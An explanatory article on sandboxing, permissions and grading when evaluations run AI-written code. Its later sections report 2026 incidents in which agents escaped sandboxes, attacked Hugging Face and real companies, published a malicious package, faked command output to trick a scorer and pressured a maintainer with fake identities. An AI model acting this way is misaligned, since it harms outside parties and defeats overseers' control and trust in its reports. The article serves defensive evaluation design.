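# Sandboxing and permission defaults for running AI-generated commands in evaluations

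## Why evaluations run what a model writes

An evaluation of an AI system is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Many evaluations of language models score the answer directly, by comparing it with a key or asking someone to read it. When the answer is a computer program or a series of commands, its value depends on what it does, so evaluators usually run it to find out. Sandboxing means running such code inside an environment, the sandbox, that limits what the code can read, change and reach. The machine that the sandbox runs on is called the host.

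The harness is the program that gives tasks to the model, collects its output and passes it on for grading. The grader is the part of the harness that turns an output into a score; it may be a test suite, a script or another model. A sample is one task given to the model once, together with the resulting output and score. Untrusted code is code or commands that nobody responsible has checked. The term doesn't imply malice, and it covers everything a model writes, even a correct one-line function.

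### One problem from HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, to measure OpenAI's Codex model. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on a large part of GitHub, a code-hosting site that already contained solutions to many existing problems.

One of the easiest problems, number 42 in the Hugging Face copy of the dataset, asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list. The prompt contains the function's first line, `def incr_list(l: list):`, a sentence describing the task, and two worked examples, the first of which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. The model has to write the rest, which Codex did in one line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. Chen and colleagues estimated that a single output from their 12-billion-parameter model had a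 0.9 chance of passing the tests for this problem, and a 0.005 chance for a harder problem that asks for a function to unscramble a string.

The test is a second function, `check`, which the prompt leaves out. It contains three assertions, each calling the candidate function on a list and comparing the result with the right answer. The function must return an empty list for an empty list, [4, 3, 2] for [3, 2, 1], and, for a list of nine numbers, the same list with each number increased by one.

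OpenAI's harness then joins the prompt, the output and the test into one program and adds a last line that calls `check` on `incr_list`. It starts a separate process, sets a three-second limit and passes the program to `exec`, the Python function that runs a string as code. OpenAI ships the `exec` call disabled, but once a user enables it, the model's line runs on the same machine as the harness. The harness doesn't inspect that line when grading. It records "passed" if all the assertions hold, "failed" if an assertion is false or any other error occurs, and "timed out" if the program exceeds the limit.

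A grader that only compared texts would reject Codex's correct answer to this problem. The reference solution, `return [(e + 1) for e in l]`, behaves identically to Codex's line but differs in a variable name and a pair of brackets. A grader could also accept a broken program because it looks like a correct one. BigCode's *Dataset Card for HumanEvalPack*, which describes an extended version of the benchmark, includes a correct and a broken solution to HumanEval's first problem, which is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The broken solution leaves out a call to `abs`, the function that drops a minus sign. Subtracting a large number from a small one then gives a negative result, which counts as "close", so the solution fails the tests although nearly every character matches the correct one. Looser measures of similarity do little better.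 Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU, a machine-translation score based on shared word sequences, for Codex's outputs, and the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

Programming contests and automatic graders for student coursework had the same problem long before language model evaluations did, because they also have to run programs written by strangers. Chen and colleagues note that contest sites judge submissions with hidden tests.

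A reader can check `incr_list` at a glance before running it, but a published result depends on far more than one function. Chen and colleagues drew 200 outputs for each of the 164 problems, or 32,800 programs in total. OpenAI's instructions for the harness include a log showing that a run of that size took 16 minutes and 11 seconds, or about 34 programs a second. A reviewer who spent one minute on each program would need about 547 hours, close to fourteen working weeks, and would have to repeat the work for each new model.

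The 200 outputs serve the metric, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k outputs to a problem passes its tests. Drawing only k outputs and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number n, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem before averaging over all of them. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k outputs picked at random from the n all fail. If 20 of 200 outputs pass, pass@1 is 0.10 and pass@10 is about 0.66. The calculation needs a verdict on every output, including the 180 that fail, and in HumanEval each verdict requires a run.

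### Three moments of execution

HumanEval runs code only after the model has finished writing it. An agent, a model that works in a loop of actions and results, needs its commands run while it is still working. Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark for agents. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as compiling software, training a model or configuring a system, and each comes with an instruction, a prepared environment, a test suite and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The agent works through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. In the version of the benchmark used in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a report on a Korean language model, the agent issues a command, the harness executes it in a sandbox, and the agent reads the output and any error messages before it writes the next command.

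In this loop, nobody can read all of an agent's commands before running any, because the fifth may depend on what the fourth printed. A reviewer could in principle read all 32,800 HumanEval functions first, though it would take fourteen weeks. When the agent stops, the test suite also runs, so a single Terminal-Bench sample includes both the agent's commands and a test of the finished work.

Execution can also happen during grading, though less obviously, when the grader collects evidence. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, the harness brings the grading scripts into the sandbox after the agent has stopped, then runs the task's verification commands there. For instance, it can display a web page that the agent built. People prepared those commands, but they act on files that a model produced.

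Sometimes a model writes the grader's commands too. The grader in *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, is an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 in the same container as the work it judges. It can open any file and run code, and its instructions require it to recompute values instead of trusting a formula or a script. Its time limit is 90 seconds per criterion, with a minimum of 40 minutes in total. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) presents a similar grader, Gandalf, which has a terminal and a file editor and chooses its own checks for each criterion. Gandalf works under a separate user account on a temporary copy of the files.

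Harnesses of this kind run untrusted code from both the agent and the grader, so protection that covers only the agent is incomplete. *Sandboxing*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) manual for its evaluation framework Inspect, lists tools, agents and scorers (Inspect's word for graders) as places where arbitrary code may run. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) separates a "solving" step, which produces the model's output, from a "scoring" step, which judges it. Its security tests are designed for the scoring step, where a harness may wrap the output in unit tests and execute it.

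### What a running program can touch

The effect `incr_list` could have on a machine depends on a few parts of the operating system. When the harness executes the joined program, the operating system runs it as a process, a running program with its own share of memory. If the model had written an endless loop, the harness could end only that process after three seconds and move on to the next output.

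Every process runs under a user account, which determines which files the process may open. A researcher who starts the harness on a laptop normally runs it under their own account, so the generated function has the same access to their documents as they do.

Adding one to each number in a list takes little more than a processor and some memory. But if the model had written a line before the `return` to open a file, the process would have to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out every program's requests for files, memory and network access. Such a request is called a system call, and the kernel can refuse it.

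A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and the network. If `incr_list` ran in a container, its extra line would reach the container's files instead of the researcher's, but its system calls would still go to the host's kernel, which all containers on the machine share. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so the system calls of `incr_list` would go to that kernel first.

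Network access is the ability of a process to open connections to other machines. `incr_list` doesn't need it, and with it, an extra line in the function could send a file to a stranger or fetch more code. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems. They are often stored in environment variables, which are named settings that a process inherits from the program that started it. A harness may keep the key to a paid model service there. If the process that runs `incr_list` inherits the key, the function can read it through an ordinary Python call, without exploiting a flaw in the operating system. Rabin and colleagues' tests cover 51 properties, including environment variables.

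### Permission and isolation

To let users check their installation, OpenAI supplies six practice outputs for a toy problem that asks for a function returning the number 1. Three are right, so the correct score is 0.5. Of the other three, one sleeps for ten seconds and exceeds the time limit, one waits for someone to type a number, and one tries to delete a folder. A person can easily spot the deletion among six short outputs, but in an evaluation of 32,800 the harness would run it without anyone having seen it.

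Leaving execution off avoids that risk but also removes the measurement. Without execution, HumanEval has no pass rate, only substitutes such as text similarity. An evaluation of a terminal agent loses even more, because the agent never sees the result of its first command and cannot show whether it would have recovered from an error. With execution on, commands that no one has read run with whatever permissions the harness gives them.

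Those powers can be large. Rabin and colleagues report anecdotally that individual researchers run generated code on personal laptops with few or no protections, perhaps because of deadlines. Caution is warranted even when the model isn't hostile. Chen and colleagues pointed out that generated programs are often incorrect, and that the public code Codex learned from includes malicious programs. They ran HumanEval in a sandbox designed to stop programs from altering the host or network, remaining there permanently, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out.

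A person setting up an evaluation must therefore decide separately whether a piece of code may run (permission) and what it can touch once it runs (isolation). A researcher's approval lets a command run but doesn't limit what it can do. A container limits the damage a command can cause, without assessing whether it should run.

*HumanEval* can be run with different combinations of permission and isolation. By default, OpenAI's own harness does not run generated code until the user edits a file to allow it. Even then, it provides little isolation. It disables some destructive Python functions, but a comment in the code warns that this is not a security sandbox. Inspect Evals has a ready-made version for the Inspect framework, which by default runs the generated code in Docker, a common container system. Changing the setting from `docker` to `local` removes that isolation without changing the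 permission to run the code, so commands run as the current user with no sandbox.

UK AISI cautions that, even with Docker selected, the code of Inspect's tools, agents and scorers still runs in the main evaluation process, and only what that code requests through the sandbox interface runs in the container. A custom grader that calls `exec` on `incr_list` directly would therefore run it outside the container, with the same permissions as the harness.

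## Deciding whether the output has to be run

A grader that never runs `incr_list` needs neither permission to run it nor a sandbox. A person setting up an evaluation should therefore first ask whether a method other than execution can tell right outputs from wrong ones, and how often it errs. Accepting a wrong output (a false positive) raises the measured pass rate, and rejecting a correct one (a false negative) lowers it.

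The choice concerns grading only, since a terminal agent's commands have to run in any case while it works.

Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs in real Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and writes a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The official grader applies the patch and runs the tests that came with the human fix, along with older tests that must still pass.

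### Comparing the text with a reference answer

When Chen and colleagues published HumanEval in 2021, most evaluations of code-writing models compared the output with a reference solution, by checking for an exact match or computing a similarity score such as BLEU. Codex's correct and incorrect programs had overlapping BLEU scores, which was evidence against this practice.

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested how well text comparison identifies correct software repairs. They took 200 patches that an agent had written for SWE-bench Verified, half of which passed the tests, and compared each with the human patch using difflib, a Python library that measures how much text two passages share. When they counted every patch with a similarity above 0.4 as correct, the verdict matched the test results 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 73% overstates the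 method's accuracy, because 0.4 was the threshold that worked best on those same patches.

### Parsing and static analysis

A parser checks that a text follows the grammar of a programming language. Static analysis also looks for faults such as undefined names or mismatched types, still without running the code. These tools are fast and consistent, but a general-purpose checker has no information about the task. The broken HumanEval solution that leaves out `abs` is valid Python with no undefined names, but it gives wrong answers.

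No tool can close this gap completely, because no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave alike on all inputs. Narrower questions can be tractable, such as whether a compiled program already contains a particular patch. *A Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Engine for Compilation-Free Patch Presence Testing* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates code into logical formulas and Z3, a program for solving such formulas, determines whether the patch is present. Z3 could process every test case, whereas the solver in an earlier system had succeeded in only 20%. The result can still be wrong if the language model mistranslates the code.

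Static checks can also be useful in training. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports that DiffuCoder, a code-writing model, scored 67.1% on HumanEval when its training reward came from static checks and 53.9% when it came from test results. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the advantage was only 0.9 points. Both benchmarks still ran the model's code to score it.

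### A model that reads the code

A language model can read the task description along with the program, which a parser can't do. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models on more than 1,400 short programs, in pairs of one correct and one broken solution. The HumanEval pairs came from HumanEvalPack. When asked for a plain yes or no, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 2.44% of the broken HumanEval programs and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. On MBPP, it accepted 6.57% of the broken programs and rejected 58.5% of the correct ones.

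Asking for more reasoning made some models worse at recognizing correct code. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct HumanEval programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73.2% when it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix. Across all five models, nearly half of the explanations for false rejections cited a logic error that didn't exist, and another 14.1% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task.

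Newer models have a different weakness, which is that they can accept many wrong patches. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared three model judges, including GPT-6 Sol, with test results for 35 agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The judges' median false-negative rates were 9.6%, 13.1% and 22.2%. With the task held constant, their false-acceptance rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the rest. A judge that is more lenient towards stronger agents exaggerates the progress from one model to the next.

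Ugare and Chandra got better results by letting the reader explore the project and by prescribing the form of its argument. In one example, two patches should both print the last two digits of a year. The first calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, which crashes because the project defines its own `format` in the same file, and that function expects a date. An unguided reader took the call to be Python's built-in `format`, which would give the right digits, and judged the patches equivalent. Ugare and Chandra's template makes the reader state what each patch changes and trace every test through the code before concluding, and with it the reader found the local definition.

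On the 200 patches, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with the tests 86% of the time after a single look at the patches, 87% when it could explore freely, and 93% with the template. On 170 harder pairs, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took 2.8 times as many steps. Some of the remaining errors on the 200 patches occurred because the model hadn't traced an execution path or had guessed a library function's behaviour from its name.

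The 93% depends on favourable conditions. The reader had the human patch and the text of the new tests, so the figure measures how well reading predicts a test run and is weak evidence about tasks for which nobody has written tests. The reader could also use a shell to run its own small Python scripts, though not the project's code. Such a grader is "execution-free" only in that it doesn't run the patch, and its own commands still need a sandbox.

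### Trained verifiers and checklists

A trained verifier is a model that has learned from past attempts with known results. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained one on records of agents' work that they had labelled by running tests, so execution happened before training instead of during grading. The verifier reads the whole record and predicts YES or NO, and its score is

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

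On attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the verifier had an AUC of 0.783, meaning it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure about 78% of the time.

A checklist needs no such training. In Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues' *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent explores the project and writes a list of criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. A second model then marks every criterion as met or unmet for each patch, and the patch's score is the weighted average.

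Both groups tested their graders mainly by selection, in which an agent attempts each task several times, the grader picks one attempt, and the official tests determine whether that attempt is correct. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used the same design and also combined the two kinds of grader. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved after selection.

| Study | Attempts per task | Picked by running generated tests | Picked without running the patch | Picked by both |
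|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 26 | 43.7 | 42.8 | 51.0 |
| Shum and colleagues | 32 | 54.6 | 62.0 | – |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 16 | 49.0 | 54.2 | – |

These figures do not show that reading is better than execution, because a model wrote the tests in the third column, and such tests are often poor. Jain and colleagues found that for most problems, fewer than 20% of model-written tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) found that the set-up whose generated tests rejected the most wrong patches (88.57%) accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

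Trained verifiers make other mistakes. Jain and colleagues' verifier classified 71.8% of attempts correctly when given the full record and 68.0% when given only the patch. This suggests that it relied partly on the agent's comments about its own work. In one case it accepted a failed attempt whose record included a claim that the fix worked. The combined method reduces both problems by keeping only the attempts the verifier ranks highest, ordering them by the number of tests passed, and breaking ties with the verifier's score.

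A verifier can be good at selecting the best attempt at a task and still grade poorly, because selection only requires it to rank attempts at the same task. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. The verifiers' AUCs differed by 0.095, and training collapsed when the verifier with the lower AUC supplied the reward.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a grader that only reads transcripts with one that also runs checks in the environment the agent left behind, using the same model for both. On 36 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks with both passing and failing attempts, the transcript reader picked a passing attempt in 24 and the grader that ran checks did so in 30. The difference isn't due to execution alone, because the grader that ran checks also followed a more elaborate procedure and received credit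 when a passing attempt tied for first place.

### What the errors do to a score

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 400 of them are correct. A reader with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates on HumanEval would accept 295 of the correct programs (73.8%) and 15 of the incorrect ones (2.44%), so the measured pass rate would be 31.0% instead of 40%.

Tests can also accept faulty programs. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 patches that had passed the official ones. The new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.78%. If the tests in the example accept every correct program, and the same share of the programs they accept is faulty, 99 faulty programs get through.

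| Grader | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Measured pass rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 400 | 0 | 40.0% | 0 |
| Reader, HumanEval error rates | 295 | 15 | 31.0% | 120 |
| Reader, MBPP error rates | 166 | 39 | 20.5% | 273 |
| Tests that miss some faults | 400 | 99 | 49.9% | 99 |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so the table is only illustrative and can't be used to rank tests against readers. But it does show that weak tests can distort a pass rate about as much as a fairly good reader does. The pass rate measured with tests depends heavily on how many faults they miss. An earlier study cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, which would give a measured rate of 43.4%.

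Tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) had a model loosen tests that seemed to demand more than the task description did, then regraded patches that had failed. Between 32% and 72% of those patches passed, depending on the comparison. If the tests in the example rejected 99 correct programs and accepted 99 wrong ones, the pass rate would be exactly 40% even though 198 verdicts would be wrong.

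The reader's errors also shrink the measured differences between models. A true improvement of 10 points appears as 7.1 points with the HumanEval rates and 3.5 with the MBPP rates. A difference of 3.5 points could easily be missed on a small benchmark.

Tests are worth using more because their errors can be fixed than because those errors are small. An evaluator can add a missing test and regrade every model's stored outputs in the same way. This can change the ranking. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

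### Running a subset to calibrate a reader

An evaluator who knows a reader's error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

true rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share of outputs that the reader accepts, q₁ the share of correct outputs it accepts and q₀ the share of wrong outputs it rejects. In the example, (0.310 + 0.976 − 1) / (0.976 + 0.738 − 1) gives back 0.40.

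In practice the evaluator has to estimate q₀ and q₁ by running some outputs, which adds uncertainty. Suppose they run 200 more programs from the same model and 80 are correct. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected pass rate then has a 95% margin of error of about 7.1 points either way. The pass rate of those 200 programs alone, without the reader's judgments, has a margin of about 6.8 points, so the correction doesn't make the estimate more precise in this case.

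A different estimator, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls PPI++, makes better use of the same runs. It starts from the pass rate in the subset and adjusts it according to whether the reader found the subset better or worse than the full set:

estimate = subset pass rate + λ × (reader's rate on the full set − reader's rate on the subset).

The best value of the weight λ depends on how closely the reader's verdicts follow the test results, and here it is about 0.67. If 43% of the subset passes, and the reader accepts 34% of the subset and 31% of the full set, the estimated pass rate for the full set is 41%. The margin of error falls to about 4.9 points. Getting the same margin without the reader would take about 380 runs.

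Checking only a small subset of examples can leave a comparison undecided. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 points between two experimental conditions. Correcting the scores with 48 checked examples per condition reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

The subset should be a random sample, and each model under evaluation needs its own. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that the reader doesn't treat different models alike, so error rates measured on one model shouldn't be reused for another. Calibration also can't remove faults in the tests. If the tests in the example supply the labels, even a perfectly calibrated reader arrives at 49.9% instead of 40%.

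### Choosing

The output doesn't have to be run when its text is enough to answer the question, such as whether the code parses or whether a patch changes only permitted files. Some questions are better answered by reading the code than by running tests. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that had passed the tests but scored badly on a checklist. They used a model to review the objections based on the checklist, and it classified 54% as substantive, such as that a fix missed the root cause.

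An evaluation has to run the output if it reports how often programs work, compares models with close scores, or measures speed or memory use. The same is true when success depends on the final state of a machine, as in Terminal-Bench. For choosing among attempts or supplying a training reward, a grader that uses fewer resources than execution can do much of the grading, provided that sound tests determine the final score.

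Running only a subset makes sense when each run takes a lot of time or setup, the model judging the outputs by reading them usually agrees with the tests, and a margin of error of several percentage points is acceptable. There is little reason to do this for HumanEval, since a full run takes only minutes. Repairs to large projects are better candidates, because each project needs its own environment with the right dependencies installed. An evaluator who can't run even a subset should report the result as the share of outputs a named model accepted, not as a pass rate, and include any known error rates for that model.

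## What can go wrong when the commands run

Anyone who runs a model's output has to know what the sandbox must protect and what it must protect against. Security engineers call this a threat model. For an evaluation, it can be two short lists, one of the sources of harm and one of the things that could be harmed.

### Sources of harm and things at stake

The simplest source of harm is a mistake by the model. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a web form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that it submitted the form several times because it predicted that another confirmation page would follow.

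Someone can also poison a model or dataset by planting harmful material in it for others to pick up. A poisoned dataset can do damage as soon as a program opens it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent uploaded one to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face's servers leaked confidential data when they processed the file, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. An evaluator who downloads a benchmark from a stranger takes a similar risk.

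An agent may obey instructions that a third party has hidden in web pages, documents or error messages, because it receives this material as text, just as it receives its orders. This is called prompt injection. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent in a cybersecurity test that tried to plant such instructions where other people's AI tools might read them.

Finally, a capable agent may work around its limits to finish its task, even if it has no goal of its own and is only trying to get past an obstacle to a passing score. The most serious incidents of 2026 began this way.

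AI-generated commands can put credentials and the host's files at risk, including the harness itself. They can also affect other samples, because harnesses run many at once and an agent that can read or change another sample's files may spoil both results. They can harm outside parties, who never agreed to take part in the evaluation. The score is at risk whenever the agent can reach the grader or the record of the run.

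| Source of harm | What happens at a limit | Mainly at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The command usually fails, and the agent does no further damage | Host files, other samples, outside parties |
| Poisoned model or dataset | The code follows a plan that someone made in advance | Host files, credentials, the score |
| Hidden instructions | The agent uses its own permissions for a stranger's purposes | Credentials, outside parties |
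| Agent working around limits | The agent tries other routes and may share what it learns | All five |

### A flaw exploited

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. They were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate, and had never meant to release it.

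The sandboxes were supposed to have no open connection to the internet, but agents sometimes need to install software. OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, an internal package server with internet access that could download outside files for them. Many agents shared one credential for this server, so agents in supposedly separate samples could leave files there for one another.

The problems began two months earlier, during training. On May 8, an agent couldn't open online documents linked in its spreadsheet task and tried unsuccessfully to get them through the package server. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

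On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and on-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that the run didn't have to stop. Responders discovered the takeover only after the server broke down under the agents' activity on July 4. They removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaws they knew of, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

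The fix worked for about a day. From July 8, agents used a different, previously unknown flaw to get through the package server to the internet. On July 9, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. Between July 11 and 13, agents used credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets and to download four private code repositories.

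Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which agents were also attacking. That day, agents exploited a published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of its host machine. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, 23 days after the earlier alert that hadn't stopped the run.

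METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the server. About 700 joined the attack. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because the flaw they had to exploit couldn't be exploited. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal answers.

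*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that count as proof of success. Many agents then looked for ways to falsify their own records because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the strings. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer made no such check. Just over 7% of the transcripts contain faked command output, all of it in small tests.

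*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a later case that also began with a blocked route. When the proxy carrying an internal OpenAI research model's permitted traffic failed, the model wrote its own network code and probed cloud services for another way to the internet.

### A setting left open

Anthropic's models reached the internet without having to defeat a sandbox. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have got online. It found three incidents across six runs, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved environments from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online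 because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Each task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In four runs of one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

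In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

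By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. A wider search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, all in the same partner's evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Meta reported a similar case in August, also in an Irregular environment with unintended internet access. An Irregular spokesperson said it was the same issue Anthropic had disclosed and involved no sandbox escape, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). One wrong setting at a shared supplier can affect several developers' evaluations.

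Protections can also fail silently. METR (2026) described two near-misses of its own, both involving outside attackers rather than agents under evaluation. In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page. The page failed open, meaning that a flaw disabled the login check without warning and let everyone in. An attacker got an agent to reveal the key to its model service and used the key for three weeks. The credits would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given them to METR for free. METR's staff were slow to notice, partly because large evaluations often cause heavy use and strange errors.

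In May, attackers probed METR's public services while a bug in its transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database holding that data wrongly included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. An initial scan of METR's own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

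### Access granted on purpose and misused

UK AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

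In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's security staff noticed the activity on July 28, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert and have found no resulting real-world harm. UK AISI acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

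The agents never tried to break out of their virtual machines. Every action went through a connection that the evaluators had opened, so a stronger sandbox would have made no difference. As in OpenAI's case, some tasks were faulty. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

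On October 9, Anthropic described milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. They occurred during ordinary work on live websites, some belonging to federal, state and local government agencies. After a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the server to complete its calculations, according to Search Engine Journal. Mythos 5 queried a database without paying the fee by using access tokens that a state agency's dashboard gives to every visitor. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after a practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

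Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on July 18 while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

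According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Anthropic considered the real-world impact of these cases minimal and has since restricted internet access during testing. OpenAI had confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

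Which precaution would have helped depends on how the agent reached the outside world. Stronger isolation and quick patching make flaws in the sandbox harder to exploit, but they don't close a connection that someone left open by mistake. A simple test before the run can reveal that kind of connection. When evaluators grant access on purpose, the test won't flag it, and protection depends on how narrow the access is and whether anyone is monitoring it.

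### Rare events in large evaluations

Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs amount to one per 47,002 runs. At that rate, an evaluator could complete thousands of runs without seeing an incident and might conclude that the set-up was safe.

Suppose that each run has the same small probability p of causing an incident, and that runs don't affect one another. A single run is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n runs are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one incident is

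1 − (1 − p)^n.

With an illustrative p of 1 in 50,000 and n = 141,006, the chance of at least one incident is about 94%. Reducing that to 1% would require a p of about 1 in 14 million. A pilot can't establish a p anywhere near that low, because a thousand runs without an incident only show, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 1 in 330.

We can split p into the probability that the sandbox has a gap and the probability that the agent goes through it. Anthropic's Siren test, published in November, gives a rough idea of the second probability. Agents do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful left outside. A second sandbox contains any agent that gets out. In more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models reached, tried to reach or looked outside the sandbox 21% to 32% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted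 To Go Rogue* (2026). They rarely misused what they found. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

If an agent goes through a gap 25% of the time and p is 1 in 50,000, then one run in 12,500 has a gap. Lowering the 25% to 2% would lower p to 1 in 625,000.

| Number of runs | Chance of an incident, p = 1 in 50,000 | Chance of an incident, p = 1 in 625,000 |
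|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 18.1% | 1.6% |
| 32,800 | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| 141,006 | 94.0% | 20.2% |

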